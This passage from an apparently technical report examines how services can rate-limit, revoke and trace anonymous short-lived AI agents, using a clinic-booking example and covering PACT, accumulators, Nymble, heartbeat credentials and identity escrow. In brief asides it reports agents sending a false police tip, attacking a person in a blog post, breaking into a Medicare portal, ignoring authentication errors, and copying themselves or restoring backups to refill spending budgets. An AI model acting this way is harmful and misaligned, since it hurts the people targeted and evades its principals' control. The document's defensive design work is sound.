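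The limit applies to whoever holds the attestation. Rescorla and Barnes's example attesters check whether an applicant is a registered company or holds a domain name, which describes an operator better than a patient. If the assistant app's operator held a single attestation, all its customers would share a limit of three requests a week. The clinic would have to raise the limit to accommodate them, and one dishonest customer could then use most of it.

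Rescorla and Barnes say that a service using their system can't keep a list of individual bots to allow or deny, and can't audit a particular bot's behaviour. They conclude that controls that depend on knowing the abuser's identity "are incompatible with anonymous authentication". This limit is partly deliberate, because they want to make it hard for websites to discriminate against particular bots. A clinic can still approximate an allow list by accepting only attesters with very strict policies, but each such attester would vouch for fewer clients, so those clients would be less anonymous.

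They also warn that a bot can obtain several credentials if registering takes little money or effort, and that patterns of abuse become harder to see. For instance, an attacker who tries stolen passwords looks like many unrelated visitors. A service that acts as its own attester could secretly give each client a different key and use it to recognise that client, unless somebody checks that all clients get the same key.

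In July, Rescorla and Barnes published a revision that replaces ARC with ACT and is valid until 20 January 2027. It is still an individual draft and carries a warning that the design hasn't had significant security analysis.

### PACT: one party vouches, another keeps the balance

The July revision borrows its structure from Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a larger project to create a standard for browsers and agents. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced PACT in June 2026. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that a website can stop large-scale abuse without identifying visitors, by checking that they stay within a reasonable limit.

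A limit, like a ban, works only if getting a new identity takes money or effort. Apple's Private Access Tokens, which use Privacy Pass, rely on the cost of an Apple device. Mozilla objects that this gives hardware makers control over who can use the web. PACT would accept anything that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an old account.

It divides the work between an anchor and a moderator. The anchor is an organisation that already knows the user, such as a VPN provider or, in our example, the insurer. It gives the user a few endorsements. The moderator enforces the limit for a service and will usually be the service itself. On its first visit to the clinic, the patient's agent exchanges an endorsement for a credential with a hidden balance. The clinic raises or lowers the balance after each visit and can refuse to renew the credential. It learns that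 one of the anchors it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one.

One of the two ways an agent can take part is by carrying its user's credential, in which case the clinic can't tell from the credential whether the agent or the patient is asking. If the agent holds six slots while it decides, the clinic lowers the balance, and the patient's next agent starts with less. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, the main technical draft behind PACT, accept that the user bears the consequences of what the agent does. Because the balance outlasts a 90-second agent, the agent has something to lose, and good conduct can accumulate from one agent to the next, which ordinary registration couldn't achieve. This counts as accountability in Feigenbaum and colleagues' sense, although nobody has to explain anything. It can also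 be harsh on a patient whose agent misbehaved because of the operator's mistake.

Alternatively, the operator can act as an anchor and vouch for its own agents, and the clinic can decide whether to accept that operator. But the operator controls how many endorsements it gives out, so this arrangement offers little protection when the operator itself is the source of the trouble, as in the three incidents from the summer of 2026.

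Hiding which anchor endorsed a patient protects the patient's privacy, because a clinic that saw an endorsement from a debt adviser or a dating site would learn something private. It also makes abuse harder to limit. Suppose the clinic accepts endorsements from the insurer, which gives each customer one, and from a free email provider. An attacker opens 100 email accounts and collects 100 endorsements. If newcomers start with three bookings each, the attacker can make 300. The clinic would like to give insured patients three bookings and email users one, but it can't tell them apart. Mozilla acknowledges that initial access therefore has to suit the weakest accepted anchor.

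The clinic could drop the email provider, but it would then turn away people whose only endorsement came from that provider. It could also start everyone with a low balance and raise it for visitors who behave well. That helps returning patients but not an agent on its first visit, which is the case that matters here. A moderator shared by many clinics would help more, because the agent could arrive with a balance its user had built up elsewhere. Abuse at one clinic would then reduce access at all of them, and the moderator would become powerful.

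According to Schlesinger and colleagues, a malicious user who can make X requests before losing a credential and has E endorsements can make X × E requests in total. For example, a user who can make three requests per credential and has five endorsements from different anchors can make 15 requests. Each additional anchor lets in more honest patients but may also raise E.

The clinic also needs to know which anchors vouch for abusers, even though it can't see who vouched for whom. Mozilla suggests that visitors submit encrypted reports that reveal only totals for each anchor. In the MoLE draft, the section on this feedback is still a note to the authors.

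A more basic problem with the protocols is that they can let services link an agent's visits. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes a way for people to use ordinary digital documents as endorsements, in which the nullifier depends on the document and the time period but not on the service. If a patient's agent enrols at two clinics in the same period, both receive the same nullifier and can link the visits. Allowing the agent to enrol only once per period would prevent this but defeat the purpose. Rescorla and Barnes have reported the issue, and they add the service's name to the calculation, which would solve it.

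Both MoLE drafts are individual proposals dated 6 July that expire on 7 January 2027. Schlesinger and colleagues say the protocols aren't final. The IETF has created a non-working-group mailing list for MoLE. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reported in June that the partners had announced no timeline for deployment.

### One credential per person

Attackers can buy as many subscriptions and phone numbers as they can afford. A personhood credential instead proves that its holder is a person, and an issuer gives each eligible person at most one. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed the general idea in 2024 without settling on an issuer. The hard part is checking that nobody enrols twice, which the company World does by scanning irises. World says it has verified about 18 million people.

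Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes to use the European Union's digital identity wallet. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free wallet by December 2026, containing identification data that is unique within that state. Showing this data to every website would identify people and allow websites to track them. Each website would also have to register with the authorities before it could ask. In Porcelli's design, only one kind of organisation asks:

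1. Once per period, the patient's wallet presents the identification data to a registered issuer, along with a pseudonym that the wallet creates for that issuer.
2. The issuer checks the data and blindly signs k tokens. It records the pseudonym and the number of tokens, but not the name.
3. The patient's browser or agent spends one token to open a session at the clinic.
4. The clinic checks the token with the issuer's public key and learns only that some person with a wallet has vouched for this visitor.

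If a clinic accepts several issuers, one person can appear there as at most

N ≤ k_1 + k_2 + … + k_m

different visitors per period, where k_i is the number of tokens from issuer i. With two issuers that each provide 20 tokens, that makes 40 sessions, enough to book every slot in the clinic's week.

The clinic would want k to be much smaller, but this is difficult because the issuer doesn't know where people spend their tokens. As a result, k also limits how many sessions a person who never reuses a token can open across all websites. Someone who visits 500 sites in a period needs 500 tokens and could spend all of them at one clinic. Porcelli therefore expects issuers to set k well above what people need for reading.

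Even this limit isn't yet reliable. It requires honest issuers and a single pseudonym per person at each issuer. Under the current specifications, a user can delete a pseudonym and get another, or hold more than one wallet, and each new pseudonym allows k more tokens.

Porcelli's ideal version would drop both the issuer and the tokens. The wallet would prove in zero knowledge that its holder has valid identification data, and derive a different pseudonym for each website and period, like the clinic's weekly nullifier. This would reduce k to 1 at each site without restricting how many sites a person could visit, and the clinic could refuse a misbehaving pseudonym for the rest of the period. But the published proof system always discloses at least one attribute, the EU's specifications for such proofs don't cover pseudonyms, and the reference wallet app doesn't enable the proofs.

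The version that could be built first provides almost no way to punish anyone. When the clinic sees abuse, it has no pseudonym to report, and the issuer, which knows the pseudonyms, can't see what people do with their tokens. The clinic can end a session, in which case the visitor loses one of their k tokens.

The Clear Human Web would also admit AI agents, because Porcelli lets people hand tokens to programs and a website can't tell who is using them. A token shows only that a person vouched for the visitor. That person may not be present or know what the agent is doing. People could also sell their tokens, which k limits but doesn't prevent. Anyone without an EU wallet, including most of the world's population, would need another way to get access.

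The proposal comes from one independent researcher, who last revised it on 31 October 2026. Blind tokens already work, but the wallets are due only this month, and the rules for registering issuers apply from 24 December.

### What a quota can contain

Schlesinger and colleagues' formula counts requests. To estimate harm, one can multiply it by D, the worst damage that a single permitted request can do:

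total damage ≤ E × X × D.

Anonymous limits reduce E and X. They work well when D is small and the attacker needs volume, as with spam, mass copying of web pages or the 40 false bookings. If an empty appointment costs the clinic 60, 40 false bookings cost it 2,400. If each person gets one credential and one booking, a single attacker can cost the clinic only 60, and the clinic doesn't need to identify the attacker.

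The same limit doesn't help when D is large. If a flaw in the booking page lets a visitor download every patient's file with one request, a quota of one request won't prevent the theft. The clinic can lower D, also without identifying anyone, by letting anonymous visitors view slots and book, but not open files or cancel other people's appointments. But these restrictions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal retrieved non-public data without using any private account.

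The formula also does not account for damage spread across many services, because each service counts only its own visitors. An agent that makes one false booking at each of 40 clinics stays within every clinic's limit. Because nullifiers differ between clinics, the clinics cannot tell that the bookings have a common source. The same property protects an honest patient who contacts a dozen clinics. A shared moderator could impose a joint limit without identifying anyone, but that limit would have to be low enough to stop the attacker and high enough to accommodate the patient.

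Rate limits don't prevent harm caused by the content of a single message. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, and MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh in one blog post. A police website that accepted only one tip per person each year would still have received the false one, because the limit has to let a genuine witness send a tip.

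## Withdrawing authority from an agent that lasts minutes

A quota limits how much an agent can do, but sometimes somebody needs to stop an agent that is still within its quota. Suppose the patient's booking agent has authority until 9:05, and at 9:00 the patient sees that it is about to book the wrong treatment. Revocation means cancelling a credential or an authority before it expires. Several parties can do this, and each cancels something different:

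- The operator can cancel the agent's key, for instance because somebody has copied it. This stops the agent and any others that share the key.
- The patient can cancel the delegation. The agent keeps its key and can go on using it for other tasks.
- The insurer can cancel the patient's own credential, which stops every agent that relies on it.
- The clinic can refuse an unidentified holder in future. Whoever made a false booking then can't make another, and the clinic doesn't learn who it was.

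If someone steals the insurer's signing key, every credential signed with it must be revoked, as the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *An Analysis of Revocation Schemes for Verifiable Credentials* explains.

The delegation expires at 9:05 without anyone having to decide, whether the agent behaved well or badly. Expiry ends the agent's authority but doesn't punish the principal, who can use the agent to make false bookings and then start another at 9:06 with a new key and a new delegation. Cancelling the key or the delegation early has the same weakness, because the replacement cost c in the deterrence inequality p × c > G is close to zero for both. Cancelling the insurance credential hurts the principal more, since the insurer knows its customer and can refuse to issue another. A block on future access hurts only if the visitor can't easily come back with a second credential.

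### How much an agent can do before it stops

Revocation is useful even when it does not punish the agent, because it limits the damage from an agent that has gone wrong. If an agent makes r requests a second and its token has T seconds left, it can make r × T more requests. At 10 requests a second, that is 3,000 requests with five minutes left and 36,000 with an hour left. If news of a cancellation reaches the clinic after d seconds, the limit becomes r × min(T, d). At the same rate, a one-minute delay would allow 600 requests.

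An agent's authority can also outlast the agent. The patient's agent shuts down after 90 seconds, but anyone who has copied its key and credential can use them for another three and a half minutes, until the credential expires. Operators therefore have a reason to set the expiry time close to the expected length of the task. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, gives each sub-agent a fresh key and a token that typically lasts minutes. The key is the sub-agent's whole identity, so replacing a stolen key means replacing the sub-agent.

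When the delegation is narrow, the number of requests a thief can send is too high a measure of the danger. A thief with a credential for one booking can send the clinic 3,000 requests, but the clinic will grant only one. The thief can still try other clinics, because they don't share a count of bookings granted.

### Four ways to find out

A clinic can check whether a credential is still valid in several ways. A certificate revocation list contains the serial numbers of cancelled credentials, and the clinic downloads a new copy periodically. A published status list has one bit for every credential, and each credential includes its position in the list. A list for a million credentials takes up 125 KB before compression. With an online status check, the clinic asks the issuer's server about a credential when an agent presents it. With short expiry, the clinic checks only the credential's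 expiry time.

| | Delay before a cancellation takes effect | If the issuer's server is down | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | until the next download | the clinic uses its old copy | that the clinic fetched the list |
| Online check | almost none | the clinic must accept or refuse blindly | which credential the clinic is checking, and when |
| Published status list | until the next download | the clinic uses its old copy | that the clinic fetched the list |
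| Short expiry | up to the remaining lifetime | existing credentials work, but nobody can renew | when the holder renews, but not where the agent goes |

Online checks are the fastest in theory, but they worked poorly in web browsers. Browsers generally accepted a website's certificate when the check got no answer, so an attacker who could block the check could defeat it. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (Bhowmick, Levin and Chung, 2025) also found that the system had become concentrated, with one delivery company, Akamai, serving 62% of all revocation responses.

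The clinic could refuse everyone when it gets no answer, but then an outage at the insurer would stop honest patients from booking. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, simulated this trade-off with 1,000 gateways, which are programs that stand in front of a tool and decide which calls to let through. When a fifth of the updates failed to arrive, gateways that checked every call and refused it if they got no answer turned away 20% of legitimate calls and needed 600 messages each. Gateways that fetched a signed log of cancellations every 10 seconds needed about 6 messages each and turned away no legitimate calls, but each let through about 51 already revoked calls. A system that pushed out cancellations and separately repaired missed ones let through fewer than one revoked call per gateway, using 8 messages. With half the updates missing, it needed 9.5 messages,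 which exceeded the researchers' preset limit of 8.1.

Downloading a whole list hides from the insurer which patient a clinic is checking, but clinics can still learn more than they should. Germenia, Manfredi and colleagues, in *Comparison of Credential Status Mechanisms for the Digital Wallet Ecosystem* (2025), point out that a credential keeps the same position in a status list wherever its holder presents it, so two clinics can use that position to recognise the same patient. A clinic can also keep checking the position for months and learn when a former patient's insurance ends.

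Some designs make the holder fetch the evidence instead. The patient's app obtains a signed, dated statement that the credential is still valid, and the agent presents both together. The clinic doesn't contact the insurer, so the insurer doesn't learn which clinic the agent visited. In OAuth Status Assertions, only the holder can request a new statement, so nobody else can keep checking the credential for months afterwards, either. *ShadowPath* (2026) instead tries to hide which credential somebody is looking up.

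A list that the clinic downloads every hour is almost useless for a five-minute delegation, which will usually expire before the clinic learns that anyone cancelled it. The list makes more sense for the insurance credential, which is valid until December. A sensible arrangement would therefore use short expiry for the agent and a status check for the principal.

### Revoking a credential nobody can see

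These methods need an identifier to look up, and an anonymous credential hides its identifier. A cryptographic accumulator gets round this by compressing all the valid credentials into one public number. In a common version, the insurer picks a large number n whose factors it keeps secret and a starting number g. It gives each credential its own prime number x and publishes

A = g^(x_1 · x_2 · … · x_m) mod n,

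where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Each holder also gets a witness w, which the insurer computes in the same way but without that holder's prime. The witness therefore satisfies

w^x = A mod n.

Suppose n = 77 and g = 2, and three patients have the primes 7, 11 and 17. Then A is 72. The first patient has x = 7 and w = 51, and 51^7 divided by 77 leaves a remainder of 72, which matches A.

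The agent can't show these numbers to the clinic, because they would identify the patient. Instead, it proves in zero knowledge that it knows an x and a w that satisfy the equation, and that x is inside a credential signed by the insurer. Without the second condition, anyone could pass the check by choosing x = 1 and w = A.

If the insurer cancels the credential with the prime 17, it leaves that prime out and publishes a new accumulator, 18. The first patient's old witness still produces 72, so it no longer works, although nobody cancelled that patient's credential. The patient's phone can repair it without the insurer's secret:

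1. It finds whole numbers a and b such that 7a + 17b = 1. Here a = 5 and b = −2.
2. It computes w' = 18^5 · 51^(−2), which means dividing by 51 twice, and gets 46.
3. It checks that 46^7 leaves 18.

The holder of 17 can't do the same, because no whole numbers satisfy 17a + 17b = 1.

The clinic only has to fetch one number, but every remaining holder has to update their witness after each cancellation. If the insurer cancels 1,000 policies a day, a phone that has been off for ten days has 10,000 cancellations to process, though it can combine them. An agent that lasts 90 seconds shouldn't spend its time on this, so the app has to keep the witness current between tasks.

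The European Union's specifications for digital identity wallets single out four constructions for this kind of revocation. In *Comparing Privacy-Preserving Revocation for the EUDI Wallet*, Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) put all four into a common form and measured them on a server and a smartphone, using parameters from a live national identity scheme. They found that none was best in every respect.

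*Do You Need a Receipt?* (Edalatnejad, Faust and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids the updates. The holder of a credential asks several servers for a certificate of its current status. The servers produce the certificate jointly, without learning whose record they have read. The prototype answered in under a second with more than a billion credentials, and running it cost $2.50 per server for a million requests. An operator that started a million agents a day could therefore afford a fresh certificate for each one. A one-second wait is short for the patient's agent, but an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds can't wait that long, so the app would have to fetch that agent's certificate in advance.

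With verifier-local revocation, clinics check for cancelled credentials themselves, so holders never update anything. As with the weekly nullifier, the agent computes a number from the patient's secret and proves that it did so correctly, but each visit uses a new base. With the same secret, 7, and remainders after division by 23, the agent sends 2 on a visit where the base is 3, and 8 on the next, where the base is 4. To cancel the credential, the insurer sends clinics the number 7. When a visitor arrives, the clinic raises that visit's base to the power of each number on its list and refuses the visitor if any result matches the number the agent sent.

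With 10,000 cancelled credentials, a clinic may have to do 10,000 calculations per visit. It could reduce this to a quick lookup if all visitors used the same base for a week, but it could then link a patient's visits during that week. In the simple version, a clinic that has the number 7 can also test its records of past visits and discover that the ones that produced 2 and 8 came from the same person. More careful versions give clinics a different value for each period, so they can link only visits from the cancellation onwards.

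### Blocking an unknown visitor

In all these methods, the issuer decides whose credential to cancel. The clinic, however, wants to refuse whoever made a false booking, and may not be able to identify them. Websites faced the same problem with Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Many blocked the whole network because they couldn't block a single abusive user.

*Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that lets a website block a single Tor user without learning the user's address. The system divides the necessary information between two managers. The pseudonym manager receives the user's network address and issues a pseudonym, but does not receive the name of the website the user wants to visit. The nymble manager receives the pseudonym and the name of the website, but not the address. It issues the user a series of tickets for that website, one for each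 short time period within a longer window, such as a day.

The nymble manager computes the tickets from a chain of secret seeds:

seed_(t+1) = f(seed_t) and ticket_t = g(seed_t).

Both f and g are hash functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a user misbehaves in period 10 and the website complains in period 50. The nymble manager gives the website the seed for period 50. From this the website can compute that user's tickets from period 50 onwards and refuse them. It can't work backwards to period 49, so the user's earlier visits remain unlinkable to one another, except for visits within the same period, which use the same ticket. The website never learns the user's address. The two managers could find it by combining their records, so users have to trust them not to.

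The system is fast. According to a set of slides also titled *Nymble*, a blocklist with 500 entries is about 17 KB and takes less than 3 milliseconds to update. Handling a window of more than 200 time periods took 9 milliseconds.

Every block expires when the window ends. *Nymble Overview* gives two reasons: a network address may pass to an innocent user, and websites should eventually forgive bad behaviour. This is awkward for the clinic, which learns that a booking was false only when nobody arrives. If the window is a day, then by Thursday the clinic can no longer block a visitor who made a false booking on Tuesday. If it is a week, the clinic can block the visitor only from Thursday until the week ends.

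BLAC, short for blacklistable anonymous credentials, was proposed by an overlapping group of researchers in 2007 and does not need the managers. Each visitor leaves behind a base and a result, as in verifier-local revocation, and the clinic puts the pair from a bad visit on its blocklist. If that pair is 3 and 2, every later visitor must prove in zero knowledge that 3 raised to their own secret does *not* leave 2. A patient with the secret 4 can prove this because 3^4 leaves 12, but the person with the secret 7 can't because 3^7 leaves 2.

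After a complaint, neither the clinic nor anyone else can link any of the abuser's visits, and the block can last for as long as the clinic keeps the entry. But every honest visitor has to give a proof about each entry, and the clinic has to check it. With 500 entries, each visit requires 500 proofs and 500 checks, whereas a website that uses Nymble only has to look up a ticket.

*zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system that deals better with misconduct discovered late. The patient's app keeps a record of its own standing, such as a reputation score or a ban. On each visit it leaves the clinic a callback, a one-time means of changing that record. If nobody arrives on Thursday, the clinic posts a penalty to a public bulletin. The app must apply any posted penalties before it can use its record again, and it proves in zero knowledge that it has done so.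 With a credit balance, by contrast, the clinic can impose a late penalty only if it has withheld the replacement credential in the meantime.

### Stopping everything below a broken link

Withdrawing an agent's authority should also withdraw that of any sub-agents it created, so if the patient cancels the main agent's delegation, the three search agents and the booking agent should lose their authority too. Expiry partly handles this. Under Yakung's *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (2026), as in other delegation chains, the main agent and all its sub-agents lose their authority by 9:05 at the latest.

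To stop the tree sooner, the clinic has to check more than the last link. In *AgentCap* (2026), the service works upwards from the agent's own credential and checks every link for revocation each time, without relying on stored results. *NostrAgent* (2026) lets a principal revoke one delegation by publishing a replacement that marks it as revoked. A service following any chain through that delegation then finds the replacement and stops, so the principal doesn't have to find and cancel every sub-agent.

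Withdrawing authority takes effect only if the service can get the current status of every link in the chain. If the status of each of four links is held on a separate server, and each server is independently available 99% of the time, all four are available at once about 96% of the time. With a longer chain, the service must more often choose between refusing an agent that may be honest and accepting one that may have been cancelled.

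### Authority that lapses unless somebody renews it

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, reverses the arrangement. A parent agent doesn't send a message to cancel its children's authority, but has to keep sending messages to maintain it. Applied to the patient's main agent and its booking agent, the procedure is:

1. Every 10 seconds, the main agent signs a heartbeat, a short statement that contains the number of the current 10-second period.
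2. The clinic sends the booking agent a random number. The agent signs it together with the latest heartbeat.
3. The clinic checks both signatures and checks that the booking agent's credential names this particular parent.
4. The clinic refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old by its own clock.

If the operator shuts down the main agent, the heartbeats stop and the booking agent soon has nothing recent to show. It can continue for at most

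W_max + Δ + ε,

where W_max is the oldest acceptable heartbeat, Δ is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the greatest difference between the two clocks. The interval appears because a heartbeat states only its period and not its exact time. With limits of 30 and 10 seconds and clocks within a second of each other, the bound is 41 seconds. At 10 requests a second that allows 410 requests, compared with 3,000 for a token that has five minutes left.

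Deochake tested this with five worker agents that kept calling tools after their coordinator stopped. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds, and the tokens would have worked for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then lost access, within the 20-second bound. In a tree of 49 agents on four levels, all 48 agents below the root lost access within 16 seconds. One agent kept trying because it was instructed to ignore authentication errors, but all ten of its attempts failed.

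Lost heartbeats can also stop honest agents. When 10% of heartbeats went missing in a simulation, the clinic's counterpart wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, and with 30% missing it refused 1.24%. A shorter limit stops agents sooner but causes more wrongful refusals. At 10% loss, cutting the limit from 30 seconds to 10 raised the rate of wrongful refusals to 1.11%.

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement, from 3,600 seconds to 40, over hour-long tokens that nobody checks after issuing them. The improvement over a five-minute certificate is only 7.5-fold, and an online check that refuses when it gets no answer would be faster than either heartbeats or certificates. The advantage of heartbeats is that the clinic doesn't have to contact anyone.

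The clinic needs the parent's public key before it can check a heartbeat, which is a problem if the two have never dealt with each other. One version of the design puts this key in the access token, so a clinic that trusts the token's issuer could accept the key. Anyone who steals the parent's private key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the clinic has to learn about the theft some other way.

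The published procedure also checks only one parent's heartbeat. If the root agent stops but a coordinator below it keeps signing heartbeats, the coordinator's workers could continue. A clinic would have to check a heartbeat from every level to rule this out.

Heartbeats mainly help principals who want to stop their own agents. A principal who is deliberately making false bookings will keep the parent running.

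### When "revoked" doesn't yet mean stopped

Heartbeats work without a message reaching the service, but most other methods depend on one. Liu, Yu and Zhang studied what happens when the message arrives at an organisation but not at the programs that enforce it. They distinguish six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It queues a message about it.
3. The recipient acknowledges the message.
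4. The recipient stores it.
5. Every gateway begins to refuse the agent.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

A system could report success at any of the first four stages while the agent is still working. A monitor that covers only those stages cannot detect this, because its records are the same whether or not the last step to the gateways worked.

In their main experiment, Liu, Yu and Zhang used 16 rented machines, eight of them gateways. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers cancelled an agent's authority and then replayed 225 calls that would each write a file or a database row. When everything worked, the gateways refused all of them. When the researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways let through 112 calls, all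 of which took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a complete repetition on separate machines. After the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call again.

The 112 calls show how much can go wrong while every visible report indicates that the revocation arrived. They were exactly the calls assigned to the disconnected gateways, so the figure doesn't measure how often such failures happen.

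A further test used a live agent that could choose its next step. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more attempts in 20 runs, and all failed. When they didn't, it made 344 calls in another 20 runs, of which 145 changed a file or a database. The agent tended to give up after a refusal, so enforcing the revocation promptly also reduced the number of attempts.

The same failure could affect a chain of eight clinics. Its head office could confirm to the insurer that it had received a cancellation while four clinics went on accepting the agent. The insurer would have to wait for a receipt from each clinic's booking system before it could tell the patient that the agent had lost its authority. An agent that lasts 90 seconds might finish before those receipts arrive. A clinic that is completely cut off can't receive a cancellation, but it can still check the expiry time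 inside the credential.

### Copies, replacements and restored versions

Cancelling an agent's authority also achieves little if a copy still has it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines agents that change their own code, run as several copies or return to an earlier version. Suppose an agent with permission to spend 100 makes two modified copies. If the system checks each copy separately against the original limit, each can be allowed to spend 100, for a total of 200.

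Zhu and Wang's remedy is a central ledger that applies the limit to the whole family of agents. When an agent splits, the ledger cancels the original's authority and divides what is left among the copies in a single step. If the original had spent 25 out of 100, the copies share the remaining 75. When a new version replaces an old one, it receives only what the old one had left. In one test, the old version had spent 90, and the ledger allowed its successor to spend only the remaining 10.

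The ledger also records every agent's ancestors. Let L be the set of identifiers for an agent and all its ancestors, and let C be the set of identifiers that somebody has cancelled. A program that controls access to each protected action requires that

L ∩ C = ∅,

which means that the two sets have nothing in common. If the operator cancels one ancestor, every descendant fails this test the next time it tries to act, including one that was offline when the cancellation happened.

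An agent restored from an old version does not regain that version's authority. Even if its code is identical to yesterday's, the ledger gives it a new identifier and deducts from its budget everything the family has used since then. Otherwise an operator, or the agent itself, could refill the budget by loading a backup.

Zhu and Wang tested the ledger on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. It decided all of them correctly, both when agents called it directly and when they sent it messages, for 64 runs in total. A simpler rule that checked each new version separately got 29 of the 32 right, and one that cancelled delegation links got 23. Zhu and Wang also killed the program at 16 points while it was replacing one agent with another. Each time, it recovered with exactly one of the two agents active.

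Zhu and Wang chose the cases to exhibit the problems their ledger addresses, so the perfect score shows that the program follows its own rules, not how common these problems are. Their prototype doesn't check who is sending it commands, which a real system would have to do. The guarantee covers only actions that go through the ledger.

A single company can set up a shared ledger for its own tools, but 40 unrelated clinics have no ledger in common. The insurer could provide one. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves part of an agent's total allowance before issuing a single-use credential. If the insurer did this for every booking, the patient's copied agents couldn't each use the same permission at a different clinic. But the insurer would have to take part in every booking as it happened, and would build up a record of when its customers' agents booked appointments.

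## Tracing an anonymous agent to a person under legal process

Revocation can stop an agent, and a blocklist can keep its owner from returning, but neither identifies anyone the clinic can sue. Suppose an agent with a valid anonymous credential finds a flaw in the booking page, copies every patient's file and shuts down 90 seconds after it started. No deposit would cover that loss. To sue, the clinic or a patient whose file is now for sale would need the owner's name.

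Identity escrow hides the name of the person behind an agent but lets a third party reveal it, only under stated conditions such as a court order. This suits short-lived agents fairly well because a trace relies on records that the service and others have kept. Nobody has to find or question the agent.

### A signature that one party can open

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. Any member of a group can sign on its behalf, and anyone can check that some member signed, but only a group manager can find out which one. If the insurer's customers form a group, the clinic can check that an insured patient's agent signed a booking request. It can't tell which patient the agent was acting for, or whether the same patient's agent also signed yesterday's request.

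In a common construction, the signer encrypts their own identity for the manager and attaches the result to the signature. The toy numbers from Schnorr's protocol are enough to show this, with remainders after division by 23:

1. The manager picks a private key, z = 6, and publishes 2^6 = 64, which leaves 18.
2. The patient's public key is 13, and the insurer has it on file next to the patient's name.
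3. The agent picks a random number, r = 4. It sends the clinic A = 2^4 = 16 and B = 13·18^4, which leaves 6.
4. The agent proves in zero knowledge that the pair conceals a public key that the insurer has certified, and that it knows the matching private key.
5. The clinic checks the proof and stores it with the request and the pair (16, 6).
6. If a court later orders a trace, the clinic hands over the pair. The manager computes 16^6, which leaves 4, and divides 6 by 4. The result is 13, because 4·13 = 52 leaves 6.

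Without the proof in step 4, a dishonest agent could encrypt a meaningless number. On the patient's next visit, the agent might pick r = 5 and send (9, 16). With realistically large numbers, the clinic would need the manager's key to tell that both pairs conceal the same patient.

Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank named the general idea in *Identity Escrow* (1998). In their setting, a visitor proves to a gatekeeper in a live exchange that they are entitled to enter, and the gatekeeper can learn who the visitor was only with an escrow agent's help. In their paper on China's agent-identity system, He et al. review this research and say that such schemes divide the power to reveal an identity among cryptographic escrow agents.

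Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya added optional escrow to anonymous credentials in 2001. With their scheme, the clinic could let agents read the list of free slots without an encrypted name and require one only for bookings. The scheme still relies on a manager who could recover a name at any time and whom everyone trusts to do so only when required. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya pointed out that several parties could share this role.

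### Sharing the power to open

A manager who works alone can open any signature for a court, for a bribe or out of curiosity, without the patient knowing. He et al. cite a 2022 paper by Vanesa Daza et al. that treats a dishonest manager as a separate adversary. A threshold scheme reduces the danger by dividing the key among n parties so that any k of them, but no fewer, can open a signature.

The manager's key, 6, can be the value at x = 0 of the straight line f(x) = 6 + 3x, this time taking remainders after division by 11. A court receives 9, from f(1) = 9, a privacy regulator receives 1, from f(2) = 12, and a patients' association receives 4, from f(3) = 15. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone fits all 11 possible keys.

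The holders can open a pair without putting the key together. For the pair (16, 6), the court computes 16^9, which leaves 8, and the regulator computes 16^1 = 16. Whoever combines the results calculates 8^2 / 16 = 4, the number the manager obtained in step 6. Neither holder has disclosed its share, so the next trace also needs two holders.

Suppose a sole manager and each of the three holders would wrongly agree to 10% of improper trace requests and be reachable for 95% of proper ones. If the three holders act independently, at least two would agree to only 2.8% of improper requests, and at least two would be reachable for 99.3% of proper ones. The scheme is better than a sole manager on both counts, but its figures depend entirely on the holders' independence. If one minister appoints all three, they may well give the same answer, which would move the 2.8% back towards 10%.

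In 2006, Stefan Köpsell, Rolf Wendolsky and Hannes Federrath combined threshold sharing with group signatures, with European rules on retaining communications data in mind. In their scheme, only the police learn the user's name, and the other parties to the trace do not. This is the closest earlier match to what the Chinese system provides, according to He and colleagues.

### Two agencies in place of shared keys

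The Chinese system divides records between two government agencies, an arrangement that He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding. If the patient and the clinic were in China, it would work like this:

1. **Identity check.** The patient opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app redirects them to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which checks their face and confirms that they are physically present. The patient does this once, however many agents they use.
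2. **Pairwise reference.** The ministry's service tells SIC that the person is real and gives it a reference number. SIC always gets the same number for this patient, but any other organisation would get a different one, so SIC can't use it to match its records with theirs. SIC issues the patient a digital identifier without learning their name.
3. **Registration of the agent's key.** The patient installs a connector from SIC on their own phone, computer or rented server. The agent generates a key pair, and SIC registers the public key and issues a credential that ties it to the patient's identifier. The national internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.
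4. **Proof at each call.** When the agent contacts a clinic that asks for accountability, it uses the credential to generate a fresh proof that a verified person stands behind it. The clinic checks the proof and keeps it.
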